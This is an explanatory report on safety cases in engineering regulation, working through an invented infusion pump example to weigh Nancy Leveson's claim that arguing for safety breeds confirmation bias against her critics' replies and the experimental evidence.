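# Confirmation bias in safety cases, and whether admitting gaps corrects it

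## What a safety case is and what it means to record a gap in one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally has to produce the safety case, and a regulator or customer reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. The practice goes back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace its theory to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic and urged engineers to write out the argument itself in full.

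In Britain, a new defence, nuclear or rail system needs a safety case for approval. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of safety engineers, lists similar requirements in other industries: a company may not convey gas in Britain until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its safety case, and nobody may build or run an offshore petroleum facility in Australia without one in force. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a safety case for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or other fluids to patients at a controlled rate.

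### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is the information used to support it, such as test results, calculations, operating records or expert opinion. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the sample claim that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. An operator might support this claim with several arguments, one based on a stress calculation and another on years of operating records.

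No single test could support a claim as broad as "this plant is safe", so authors split it into narrower claims, often one for each hazard, until each is narrow enough for a particular report to bear on it. Many draw the result as a diagram. In the Goal Structuring Notation, rectangles hold claims, circles hold references to evidence, and a hollow diamond under a rectangle marks a claim that the authors have left undeveloped. The engineers who maintain the notation warn in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) that using it does nothing to establish that an argument is true.

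Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that most steps in a safety case are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. They also regard the evidence as typically imperfect. Testers may cover too few situations, follow the procedure carelessly, or test the wrong version of the software. So every real safety case has gaps, and its authors have to decide which to write down.

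### Who writes it, who reviews it and what they decide

In British nuclear regulation, the dutyholder, which is the organisation legally responsible for safety, writes the safety case. ONR expects competent people inside that organisation to have authority over the case, typically those directly responsible for safety, and expects the operators who will use it to help prepare it. However, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, complained of owners who routinely paid outside consultants to write their safety cases, some of whom might never have seen the type of aircraft involved. ONR reprints his complaint as a warning to its inspectors.

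The dutyholder should write the case so that independent reviewers, who may include the regulator's inspectors, can examine it. In the nuclear industry the decision is usually whether the project may move to its next stage, for instance from design to construction or from commissioning to operation. ONR allows an operator to carry an unresolved issue forward if it justifies doing so and has a plan for resolving the issue. ONR announced the current guide in June 2026, in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), as part of an effort to make safety cases practical, operational documents again.

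FDA's decision on an infusion pump is narrower. The agency asks whether the new pump is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, meaning that it is as safe and effective as the older pump and raises no different questions about safety. The manufacturer writes the safety case, and FDA reviewers check its arguments against data from pumps already in use, among other things. Safety cases can also inform decisions after launch. According to SCSC, these include whether to change the system, whether to collect more evidence and when to retire it.

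Safety cases fit most naturally with goal-based regulation, which sets a safety outcome and leaves the developer to show how it is met. Prescriptive regulation instead states which design features or safety procedures the developer must use. British law leans towards the goal-based style. An employer must protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and ONR contrasts such duties, which usually leave the choice of method open, with prescriptive ones. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* for safety documentation describes most of the regulator's licence conditions as goal setting. Most regimes mix the two styles. A British nuclear operator must keep radiation exposures inside any fixed legal limits and then reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. FDA's recommendations, which are not legally binding, let a pump maker set out its safety case in any format but list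 hazards to address and tests to perform.

### An invented infusion pump

A fictional company that builds infusion pumps for hospital wards can illustrate the remaining terms. FDA lists over-delivery among the hazards of such pumps and tells makers to examine software as one source of danger. The company's safety case therefore includes the claim that software causes a dangerous overdose less than once in a million hours of use. The evidence is a test log covering a total of 10,000 hours of pump operation, during which the company saw no failures.

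An argument connects the log to the claim. It holds only if the tests resembled real use on a ward, any overdose would have shown up in the log, and 10,000 hours without a failure is a good enough guide to a million hours.

The million hours are counted across all pumps together, so a group of hospitals running a thousand of them day and night would reach that total in about six weeks. If the pumps only just failed to meet the claim, the group would have one dangerous overdose about every six weeks on average. The company has tested for a hundredth of the million hours.

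### Four kinds of recorded gap

ONR expects a safety case to identify potential weaknesses "in the design or the safety case" and to make clear how the dutyholder is dealing with outstanding issues of safety significance. Engineers use different terms for these weaknesses in different places, so this report calls any weakness that someone has written down in a safety case or alongside it a "recorded gap". Four kinds matter most, and a single fault in the pump's software can be recorded as each kind in turn.

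An **assurance deficit** is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. One example is the gap between the 10,000 hours tested and the million hours claimed. Hawkins and colleagues describe another that could apply to the pump. Nobody has run a control flow analysis, which checks the paths a program can take, so nobody knows whether the code contains a loop that the program can never leave. The analysis might support the claim or count against it, but until the company runs it, the company can record only that it does not know whether such a loop exists.

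A **defeater** is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a reviewer reads the pump's code and finds a routine that waits for the flow sensor to respond, with no time limit. If the sensor failed, the software might wait forever. Nobody has seen this happen, but the doubt now concerns a specific routine in the code.

Writers on safety arguments, whose work SCSC summarises, distinguish defeaters by where they strike:

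- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. A hospital trying out the pump reports an overdose, and the pump's log points to the software.
- An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference. The testers ran the pump at a steady rate, while nurses change the rate many times in a shift.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. The testers had loaded last month's version of the software.

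A residual defeater is one that the authors have examined but not removed, and that remains in the case the regulator accepts.

Deficits and defeaters are not sharply distinct. "Nobody has checked for endless loops" is a deficit, but reworded as "the code may contain an endless loop", it can look like a defeater. A workable test is to treat the doubt as a defeater if the doubter can point to something specific. The case's author resolves a deficit by finding out what is missing, but has to answer a defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken, repairing the argument or weakening the claim.

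An **open hazard** is a danger in the system that the developer knows about but has not yet dealt with. Engineers track it in a hazard log, which lists the system's known hazards and the status of each. The company's engineers now unplug the flow sensor on the test bench. The software hangs while the motor keeps turning, and the drug keeps flowing. The engineers log "over-delivery after loss of flow sensor" as open, and it stays open until they have changed the code and tested the change.

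A **waiver** is a known breach of a requirement that an authorized person has allowed to stand. The company's coding rules forbid any routine to wait without a time limit. Properly fixing a routine that breaks this rule will take three months, so the head of engineering signs a document that lets the first 200 pumps ship with the breach, on condition that each carries a printed warning for nurses. A waiver is distinct because a named person has decided to accept the breach. The breach need not endanger anyone. If the endless wait had been in the routine that dims the screen at night, the company would still have broken its rule and needed a waiver.

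Deficits and defeaters concern the argument, an open hazard concerns the pump, and a waiver concerns a rule. The same fault can belong under several of these headings, but a company may record it under only one. For example, an engineer may log the dead sensor as a hazard while the author of the safety case, working from last month's test report, leaves the claim about overdoses unchanged.

### A gap in the argument and a danger in the system

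A gap in the argument can exist without a danger in the system, and the reverse is also true, so a list of recorded gaps is not a list of dangers.

A safety case can have a gap where there is no danger. Suppose the company has not run its control flow analysis and the reviewer has never looked at the code, but the code in fact contains no endless loop. There is still a deficit, because nobody is entitled to full confidence, though it puts no patient at risk. Hawkins and colleagues similarly call deficits blind spots, where an engineer who looks may find nothing wrong. They nevertheless think recording a deficit is useful, because it shows engineers where they might find evidence against the claim.

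A danger can exist even when the argument about software has no gap. The company may have resolved every doubt about its software, and its claim about overdoses may be true. But if a nurse hangs the pump much higher than the patient's arm, the drug can run in by gravity, which FDA lists as a cause of uncontrolled flow. The software claim doesn't cover this danger. The safety case as a whole can fairly be said to have a gap, because it omits a hazard, but nobody has recorded that gap, so readers won't find it by going through the list.

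The argument can still hold when a hazard is open. If flow sensors fail only once in fifty million hours, the hang that the engineers found on the bench causes far fewer than one overdose per million hours. That is compatible with the claim, though the engineers should still fix the hang.

The number of recorded gaps is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. A short list may come from a safe pump or from a company that did not look hard, and the reader usually cannot tell which. SCSC argues that a safety case that leaves its main claim unproved is still valid, and may even be more useful than one that succeeds, because people learn from it that nobody has yet shown the system to be safe.

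That is a lot to expect of authors, because the organisation writing the case usually wants permission to build, sell or operate something, and a safety case is by definition an argument for safety. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that this arrangement invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or has set out to show. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, count this among the credible criticisms. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, mostly literature reviews, interviews with practitioners and accounts of individual projects, so past use does not settle the matter. It is therefore still open whether the form of a safety case biases the people who write it and, if it does, whether making them record the gaps helps.

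## The argument that safety cases invite confirmation bias

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, many people in the United States wanted offshore operators there to write safety cases, as British operators already did. Leveson, an expert consultant to the presidential commission on the oil spill, read everything she could find on safety cases. In an MIT working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued against requiring them in the US. She uses "safety case" there only for an argument for why a system is safe, and "assurance case" as the general term, so some of her critics are defending documents that she wouldn't call safety cases.

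In 2014 Leveson summarised the paper on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a discussion named after a newspaper article, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014). She gave four objections to safety cases, with confirmation bias first. The others were that regulators cannot be experts in every type of argument a company might use, that the US government would never hire enough of them, and that nobody has shown safety cases to work better than other forms of regulation. She later made a related argument in a paper on the limitations of safety assurance and the Goal Structuring Notation, which *Nancy's White Papers*, a list of her recent work, dates to July 2020.

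### The premises and the conclusion

Leveson sets out the reasoning most plainly in the slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. Together with her 2014 remarks about reviewers, they give this argument:

1. Someone can always produce an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is.
2. People attend to evidence, and interpret it, in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves. Engineers who set out to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is.
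3. Reviewers who receive the argument suffer from the same bias as the people who wrote it.

She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe.

The invented infusion pump example shows how this might happen. The company asks an engineer to support its claim about overdoses. Her test log shows no failures, so she spends her time looking for reasons why the tested hours resemble real use on a ward. The reviewer then reads her argument and checks whether the hours are representative. If the company had asked how the software could kill a patient, the same engineer, no more honest or competent, might have started by unplugging the flow sensor, which would have revealed the hang on the first morning.

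In this argument, only the points about the engineer and the reviewer concern bias. If someone can always argue for safety, a good argument for it proves little, even if everyone involved is impartial.

### How much a persuasive safety case proves

If engineers can literally "always" produce a persuasive safety case, a regulator learns nothing from receiving one, since she would have received it whether or not the system was safe. Leveson needs only the weaker claim that engineers can write a persuasive case for an unsafe system nearly as often as for a safe one.

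Some invented rates show why. Suppose that 90% of the systems that reach a regulator are safe, and that engineers can write a persuasive safety case for 95% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe, and 855 of those come with a persuasive case. The other 100 are unsafe, and 80 of those come with one too. So the regulator sees 935 persuasive cases, and the chance that any one of them describes a safe system is

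855 / (855 + 80) ≈ 91.4%.

She would have put the chance at 90% before opening the document, and reading its several hundred pages changed her estimate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

A persuasive case multiplies the odds of safety by the ratio of the two rates, 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.19. This raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1. The length of the case and the quality of its diagrams matter only if they are harder to achieve for an unsafe system. The regulator would learn more if a company failed to write a persuasive case. In this example, 45 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones have none, so the chance of safety would drop from 90% to about 69%. But that happens only 65 times in 1,000, and a company whose first draft fails to persuade will probably write another.

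Nobody knows the real rates, and at least one practitioner's experience suggests that writing a case for an unsafe design is harder than Leveson supposes. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a second discussion on the same mailing list, Tracy White (2014) describes a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. A commission of inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, and White set out to argue that it made the train safer. The evidence showed that fitting the release increased the risk and that removing or disabling it would reduce the risk overall, so White could not make the intended claim.

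This shows that an author can follow the evidence even when it counts against the goal. It is a weaker reply to the first premise, because it doesn't rule out that someone could have written a persuasive case for the door release. A less careful engineer might have cited the commission's recommendation and stopped there.

Another reply is that every other form of approval has the same weakness. Peter Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper that borrows its title, agrees with her that it is hard to produce evidence that something is safe. He adds that prescriptive rules have the same problem, because they imply that whoever follows them will be safe. Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime in the 1990s and later led the development of Australia's offshore safety regulator, so he has a stake in the matter. But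 his point holds, because the same arithmetic applies to any certificate. If 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones can comply with a rulebook, a certificate of compliance is no better evidence of safety than the safety case above.

So the first premise favours prescriptive regulation only if unsafe systems fail prescriptive checks more often than they fail to get a persuasive safety case. Leveson has a reason to expect this, because prescriptive rules rest on historical precedent. A rule that engineers wrote after an accident will catch the next design with the same fault. Wilkinson answers that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. Both points hold, but for different systems, because precedent helps much more when new designs resemble old ones.

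### Honest error, wishful error and deliberate omission

Participants in the 2014 discussions used "confirmation bias" for several kinds of conduct that need different remedies. Suppose a few of the pump company's test logs end early, and the safety case treats them as harmless. This could have happened in at least three ways.

One is confirmation bias in the strict sense. The engineer has nothing to gain from the result, but she is looking for support for the claim about overdoses, so she assumes the short logs are a recording fault and moves on. Changing the question she is asked would help, but changing her pay or moving her to an independent firm with the same instructions would not. Her manager could ask her to find a way for the pump to overdose a patient, or have her write down before the tests which results would count against the claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025)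 accepts this much of Leveson's criticism when it says that a good safety case also requires attention to why the system may be unsafe. The first topic paper in SCSC's handbook is also about avoiding bias.

Motivated reasoning is error driven by a wish for a particular conclusion. In this case, the engineer knows that the pump has to ship by the end of the quarter. He considers whether the software hung, but he demands much stronger proof of a hang than of a recording fault, because a hang would delay the launch. He sincerely believes his conclusion. Asking him to look for hazards would help less than it helped his colleague, since he could comply by finding minor ones. The better remedy is to give the judgement to someone who loses nothing if the launch slips.

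Civil aviation has tried to limit confirmation bias through independent review. Tom Ferrell (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, describes how several government specialists and designees, engineers who check compliance on the regulator's behalf, review each other's work. At least one of them is supposed to be free of the project's cost and schedule pressures. Ferrell thinks this keeps confirmation bias fairly low, but that the system breaks down when such pressures enter it, sometimes through politics, or when reviewers check the format of the data instead of its technical content. Independence alone would not prevent the second failure.

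A manager who suspects that the short logs conceal overdoses and leaves those test runs out of the safety case is engaging in selective advocacy, not acting on a mistaken belief. An independent reviewer who sees only the document cannot tell that the runs are missing. The remedy is to take the choice away from the manager, for instance by requiring the company to register every test before running it and to hand over all the raw logs, with penalties for leaving any out. Regulators can also repeat some of the tests themselves. White points out that a safety case author can leave out unfavourable evidence, just as a developer under prescriptive rules can ignore an unfavourable test result, and calls both plain dishonesty.

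Some of Leveson's own complaints fall into this last category. After her paper came out, government employees, company lawyers and engineers called her, and she reports that some of the American companies promoting safety cases hoped to escape existing procedures and "write anything they want". If she is right, the problem at those companies is motive, and training their engineers to resist confirmation bias would do little about it. Her evidence is private conversations, though, and Wilkinson replies that complying with the British regime was neither cheap nor easy.

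The three are hard for a regulator to tell apart, because when she discovers the short logs she sees the same omission each time. To distinguish them, she would need to know what the author believed and wanted. A regime that must work without that knowledge therefore needs more than one of the remedies.

### Whether reviewers adopt the author's point of view

Leveson's argument depends heavily on whether reviewers catch what biased authors miss. If they reliably did, the authors' bias would waste time and money but would put few unsafe systems into service. In a message of 4 February 2014, Leveson says her concern about confirmation bias is with the review process.

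Leveson gives an example from a research project on a new air traffic control standard. Agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written the standard, and a very long list of people had vetted it, but the supporting analysis was "dangerously incomplete". Her team easily found important cases that it had missed, and she thought that its probabilities, particularly for human behaviour, had no basis. If her account is accurate, many qualified reviewers can approve a bad analysis, but it does not establish why these reviewers did. They may have adopted the authors' point of view, but Leveson also blames the methods, which assumed that only component failures cause accidents. An impartial reviewer who shared that assumption could have missed the same cases.

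Wilkinson agrees that confirmation bias is serious and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on a regulator who rigorously challenges the safety case. He thinks her paper neglects this. In the invented example above, such a regulator could make a large difference. Suppose the regulator's questions reduce the share of unsafe systems whose cases still persuade from 80% to 10%, and the share of safe systems whose cases still persuade from 95% to 90%. Then 810 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones are approved, so an approved system has about a 98.8% chance of being safe, up from 90% before approval.

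In practice, a regulator's ability to do this depends partly on staffing. By Leveson's figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had roughly 100 staff checking 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She and Wilkinson disagree less than they seem to. He says that a safety case regime works if the regulator is strong, which is compatible with her view that the American regulator won't be.

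More staff would not be enough if each new reviewer adopted the author's view of the system. Wilkinson offers evidence that the British and Australian regimes expect inspectors to resist this, but not that inspectors do. Leveson describes a conversation with a European regulator who accepted probabilistic arguments because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the results were reasonable, he had no answer. A reviewer in that position can check little more than whether the argument is consistent, and the author's choice of what to include matters most in such a review.

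Peter Ladkin doubts that confirmation bias is specific to safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) observes that an assessor always faces documents containing arguments and evidence, and probably a couple of the people who wrote them. This happens both under a safety case regime and in civil aviation, which Leveson cites as a success of prescriptive regulation. Some companies submit the same material for the same equipment to both, so any psychological pull should operate equally in both settings. Ladkin also works closely with between six and twelve professional assessors and has seen no systematic bias in them.

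The point about identical documents is a good one, and Leveson needs to answer it by saying what a safety case adds. Perhaps it adds an explicit conclusion and the reasoning that leads to it, whereas a reviewer with a list of required tests only has to ask whether each result meets its limit. But that difference in presentation may be small when companies reuse their material, as Ladkin describes. His personal observations are weaker evidence, because if an assessor overlooked a hazard due to how a document presented it, a colleague who had read the same document might well overlook it too.

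Ladkin also objects to the term "confirmation bias", which he says originally meant that someone believes a thing, acts on it, experiences the world as if it were true and ends up believing it more. He thinks the charge is hard to sustain when the belief turns out to be correct. Leveson replied that this is not the definition in the psychology literature and that he appeared to have made it up. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because in the same exchange Ladkin grants that people may accept a safety case because it is long and because dedicated, honest people worked hard on it. He calls that a bias "worthy of a name" but wants a different name for it. It also seems wrong to make bias depend on the outcome, since an engineer who ignores the short test logs has handled her evidence badly even if the pump happens to be safe.

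Ladkin does see vague rules creating bias in practice. The international standard IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer reuse software that has already proved reliable elsewhere, provided that the documentation is "adequate" and the new setting is "sufficiently close" to the old one. He says most people don't know what documentation would be adequate, and when they find out, they protest that nobody has it. Assessors then come under pressure to accept less. He would specify in advance what evidence is good enough. He presents this as something any regime needs, but it also brings him closer to Leveson's position, since it leaves the developer less room to choose.

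### Leveson's alternative

Leveson wants engineers to use required procedures to look for ways a system could cause harm, and to design safety in from the start.

She favours her own method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for the search. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. The analyst first models who or what controls what, and through which feedback, then identifies the constraints on behaviour that would prevent an accident, and finally looks for scenarios that would break them. For the infusion pump, the model would include the nurse, the software, the motor and the flow sensor. One constraint would be that the motor must not keep running without a flow reading. An analyst who asks how the software could violate this constraint quickly finds the endless wait for the sensor, without having to estimate how often sensors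 fail.

In her slides, Leveson reports that an STPA assessment of a new American missile defence system held up its deployment and testing for six months, because the analysts found so many ways it could launch a missile inadvertently. In many of these, all the components were working exactly as intended. She calls it a "non-advocate" assessment, so the analysts differed from the people who write a typical safety case in their role as well as their method. The result is impressive, but it comes from the method's inventor, and it can't show how much was due to STPA and how much to having people whose job was to find problems.

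Leveson's model for the required procedures is MIL-STD-882, an American defence standard. It lists tasks in management, hazard analysis, design evaluation and verification, and the customer chooses which the developer must carry out. The developer writes a safety plan, which the customer approves, and has to identify, track and control hazards throughout the system's life. Leveson admits that this approach isn't perfect, but she prefers it because she thinks engineers do not yet have the methods to determine whether a design meets a broad safety goal.

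The last element of the argument is timing. Leveson says that nobody can add safety to a finished system or "certify it in", and a company that has already built its pump has a strong incentive to argue that the design is good enough. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* similarly warns of a paperwork culture, in which people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe instead of making it safe. Habli and colleagues reject one version of this criticism because engineers do not always wait until the end of development to produce safety cases. An early safety case can still influence the design, which answers the objection about timing. But it is still an argument for safety, so the objection about bias remains.

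### Whether a required procedure escapes the bias

Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for the environmental control system of an underground railway in Asia, challenged Leveson most directly. He agreed with her about confirmation bias, but he called it a natural human failing and expected it under every form of regulation, because a developer always makes statements to a regulator and supplies evidence for them, and "facts can be selective". He asked her how prescriptive rules would make the bias any less likely.

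Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, answered that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer just follows it without having to select which information to give the regulator, and cannot leave negative evidence out of consideration.

This answer is strong for some requirements. If a rule requires the pump company to unplug the flow sensor while the motor is running and report how much drug comes out, the engineer has little to interpret. Her hopes for the pump don't affect the measurement, and a missing result is easy to spot.

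It is much less convincing for a requirement such as "carry out a hazard analysis". The engineer still decides which hazards are credible, how far to pursue each one and when to stop, and can make all these decisions in the pump's favour. MIL-STD-882 leaves her this freedom, since Leveson herself describes it as specifying what developers should do but not how. The people behind the air traffic control standard in Leveson's example had carried out an analysis with fault trees and event trees, both established techniques, and it was still dangerously incomplete. They would have satisfied a rule that merely required an analysis. Chambers similarly complained from experience that beautiful paperwork for a review or test often has no bearing on how effective it was.

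A required procedure can remove the choice of which tasks to do and report, but it removes bias from the work itself only where the instructions are specific enough to leave little to judgement. Much of the promise of Leveson's alternative therefore comes from the instruction to search for harm, which a regulator could give under either style of regulation.

Chambers's own project combined the two. The railway standards prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case. His described what the team had planned to do, what it had done and what evidence it had. Most of the detail was in the hazard log, which a project of 50 people maintained for three years. At the end, he went through the log to verify that there was evidence of corrective action for every hazard. Leveson replied that this was a final report on a prescriptive process, which everyone writes, and not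 a safety case in her sense. That is consistent with her definition, but it narrows her objection to purely goal-based regimes. The objection then has little force against a safety case added to required hazard analysis.

Wilkinson describes Britain's offshore regime as another mixture of prescriptive and goal-setting rules. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, had recommended both. Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British rules improved hazard identification. For some companies, writing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations in such a structured way. This is some evidence that requiring a safety case can lead companies to look for hazards as well as reassurance. But the review dealt with perceived benefits and drawbacks, and a company may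 perceive an improvement that isn't there.

Doing without the argument also has a drawback. White thinks a regime like MIL-STD-882 leaves its evidence unexplained, because the developer shows that it has done the tasks without saying why they are enough to make the system safe. Piper Alpha had a deluge system, fire-resistant living quarters, lifeboats and emergency shut-off equipment. In White's reading, Cullen wanted somebody to explain how these together made the platform safe. Leveson could accept the need for such an explanation and still deny that a regulator should certify a platform because the explanation is convincing.

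### The dispute over accident rates

Leveson also made an argument that does not depend on psychology, writing in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". The claim attracted a lot of attention. The US Chemical Safety Board published her paper and Wilkinson's review in *Working Papers on the Safety Case Regulatory Model and its Attributes* (2014), a collection from the period of its Deepwater Horizon investigation. Wilkinson found that she gave no source for the claim and that published North Sea data did not support it. He also thought she relied too much on the loss of the Nimrod, whose safety case he considered seriously flawed.

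His data do not show that safety cases work either. The series he cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced the offshore regime, so it cannot be used to compare the periods before and after. He acknowledges that major accidents are too rare, and have too many other causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of a safety case.

Leveson has made a similar point against her opponents. According to the newspaper article that started the 2014 discussion, Europe had a third as many chemical accidents as the United States, but she called it "dicey at best" to link such differences to a style of regulation. She noted that Britain's good record on occupational safety was at least a century older than its safety cases. The same caution applies to her own comparisons. She points out that civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, have excellent records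 without safety cases. But Wilkinson observes that prescriptive rules are much easier to write for submarines, because one organisation runs a small number of submarine classes, while many different companies run offshore platforms that are nearly all unique.

Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, placed himself on the other side of the debate from Leveson. He nonetheless agreed with her that nobody should make sweeping claims about which form of regulation works best, and he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, uses safety cases properly and consistently. He wrote that the scientific disagreement between the two sides was about how an explicit safety argument affects reviewers, and he suggested experiments to resolve it. Researchers could test whether writing out the argument helps or hinders a reviewer in finding its weaknesses. They could also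 lead some reviewers to believe beforehand that a system is probably safe, and measure how many errors those reviewers then miss. Some relevant research may already have existed. The following year, Chris Hobbs wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers had shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

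## Evidence that authors and reviewers of safety cases are biased

Hobbs makes a claim about the finished document. Testing Leveson's critique also requires a comparison, because the critique implies that engineers who argue that a system is safe miss hazards they would have found if asked to look for them.

### A trial that would test the critique

To test for this bias directly, researchers could randomly assign engineers to two groups and give both the same system and the same amount of time. One group would argue that the system is safe, and the other would look for ways it could hurt someone. The researchers would then compare how many real hazards each group reported. They could plant hazards in the system so that they know which ones are real. For the invented infusion pump, they might write 20 faults into the design, including the endless wait for the flow sensor.

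Planting the faults would also deal with an objection from Ladkin, who doubts that anyone can identify confirmation bias without making assumptions about how the world is. The researchers in this trial would know the truth about the pump, at least for those 20 faults.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose the engineers looking for hazards find 12 of the 20 on average and the engineers arguing for safety find 9, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. About 30 engineers per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could run Rae's proposed test of reviewers on the same pump, by counting the planted faults that reviewers miss with and without a written argument.

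Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Habli and colleagues list the lack of control studies among the obstacles to evaluating safety cases, along with a shortage of public examples, companies' inability to share data and a lack of funding. They also doubt that senior managers would pay to do the safety work on a real project twice. That would seriously hinder a trial on an aircraft or a railway, but much less so a trial with 60 engineers and a hypothetical pump. However, the small trial would leave out the deadlines and career pressures that may make the bias worse in practice, and the months of work in which an engineer might notice her own mistake.

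### Experiments on people in general

The evidence for confirmation bias is much better outside engineering. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set obeyed the rule, which was that the numbers had to increase. Many students guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". They tried sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that these obeyed the rule, and announced the wrong answer. Only six found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the numbers didn't have to go up by two. An engineer who runs the pump for another hundred hours at a steady rate is much like a student trying 8, 10, 12.

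Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied how people read evidence that somebody else has collected, which is closer to a reviewer's job. In 1979 they gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study found that it does and the other that it doesn't. They swapped the methods of the two studies for some students, so that the quality of the methods could not explain the results. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. However, these students had strong opinions beforehand, while a reviewer may have no opinion about a new pump until she reads the safety case.

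Engineers might be better at this than students. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) surveys the psychology of judgement for people who assess safety. Experts do better than other people at tasks they have learned rules for, but they seem to make the same kinds of mistakes when they think through an unfamiliar problem. Strigini expects expert engineers to find design errors fairly reliably, because they recognise the signs of a flaw. They may miss kinds of flaws they haven't met before, and errors of omission are particularly hard to find.

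He refers to an experiment on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can fail, that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. The researchers showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each would be to blame. Other people saw a version with several major causes removed. This second group should have assigned about six times as large a share of failures to "all other problems" as the first group did, but they assigned only about twice as much. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

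The mechanics underestimated the missing causes because the diagram didn't show them, not because of confirmation bias. They had no belief to defend, and nobody had asked them to argue for anything. A reviewer reading a hazard list under prescriptive regulation could make the same mistake, so the experiment supports Leveson's claim that reviewers miss things, but not her explanation.

Strigini adds that experience may not help much, because people become experts by seeing many cases and learning how each turned out, and nobody sees many examples of a system that fails less than once in a billion hours. He therefore thinks it more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that a system will miss a very demanding target than one who predicts that it will meet it, because the pessimist has probably seen systems miss such targets. He warns that his selection of sources favours a pessimistic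 view of human judgement, and that the results of small experiments are hard to apply to particular experts.

### Studies of safety cases and the people who work with them

Hobbs's own experiment is less relevant to Leveson's argument than his paper's title suggests. It tested whether the notation engineers use to write a safety argument influences the argument's structure. This matters for choosing a notation, but a safety case can have an unusual structure and still cover every hazard.

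Greenwell, Knight and colleagues suspected that fallacies were common in safety cases. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, they found eight publicly available arguments from real safety cases and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each one and marked the faulty reasoning, then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Fallacies on the final list |
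|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3, of which 1 withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In a typical example, the case for flying aircraft closer together gave four reasons to believe that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The other three were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. Both reviewers also noticed that the whole-airspace case concluded that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. It didn't consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region, which could conceal a hazard.

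It is hard to tell how much bias contributed to these fallacies, because any fallacy in an argument for safety makes the safety claim look better supported than it is, whether the author was biased, careless or badly trained. The omission of key evidence, the category closest to Leveson's complaint, accounts for only 5 of the 45 fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that authors do not wilfully deceive, and they examined the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Both European airspace cases were preliminary. Nobody checked documents from a prescriptive regime in the same way, so there is no baseline for comparison. The reviewers had also set out to find fallacies, which could have biased them too.

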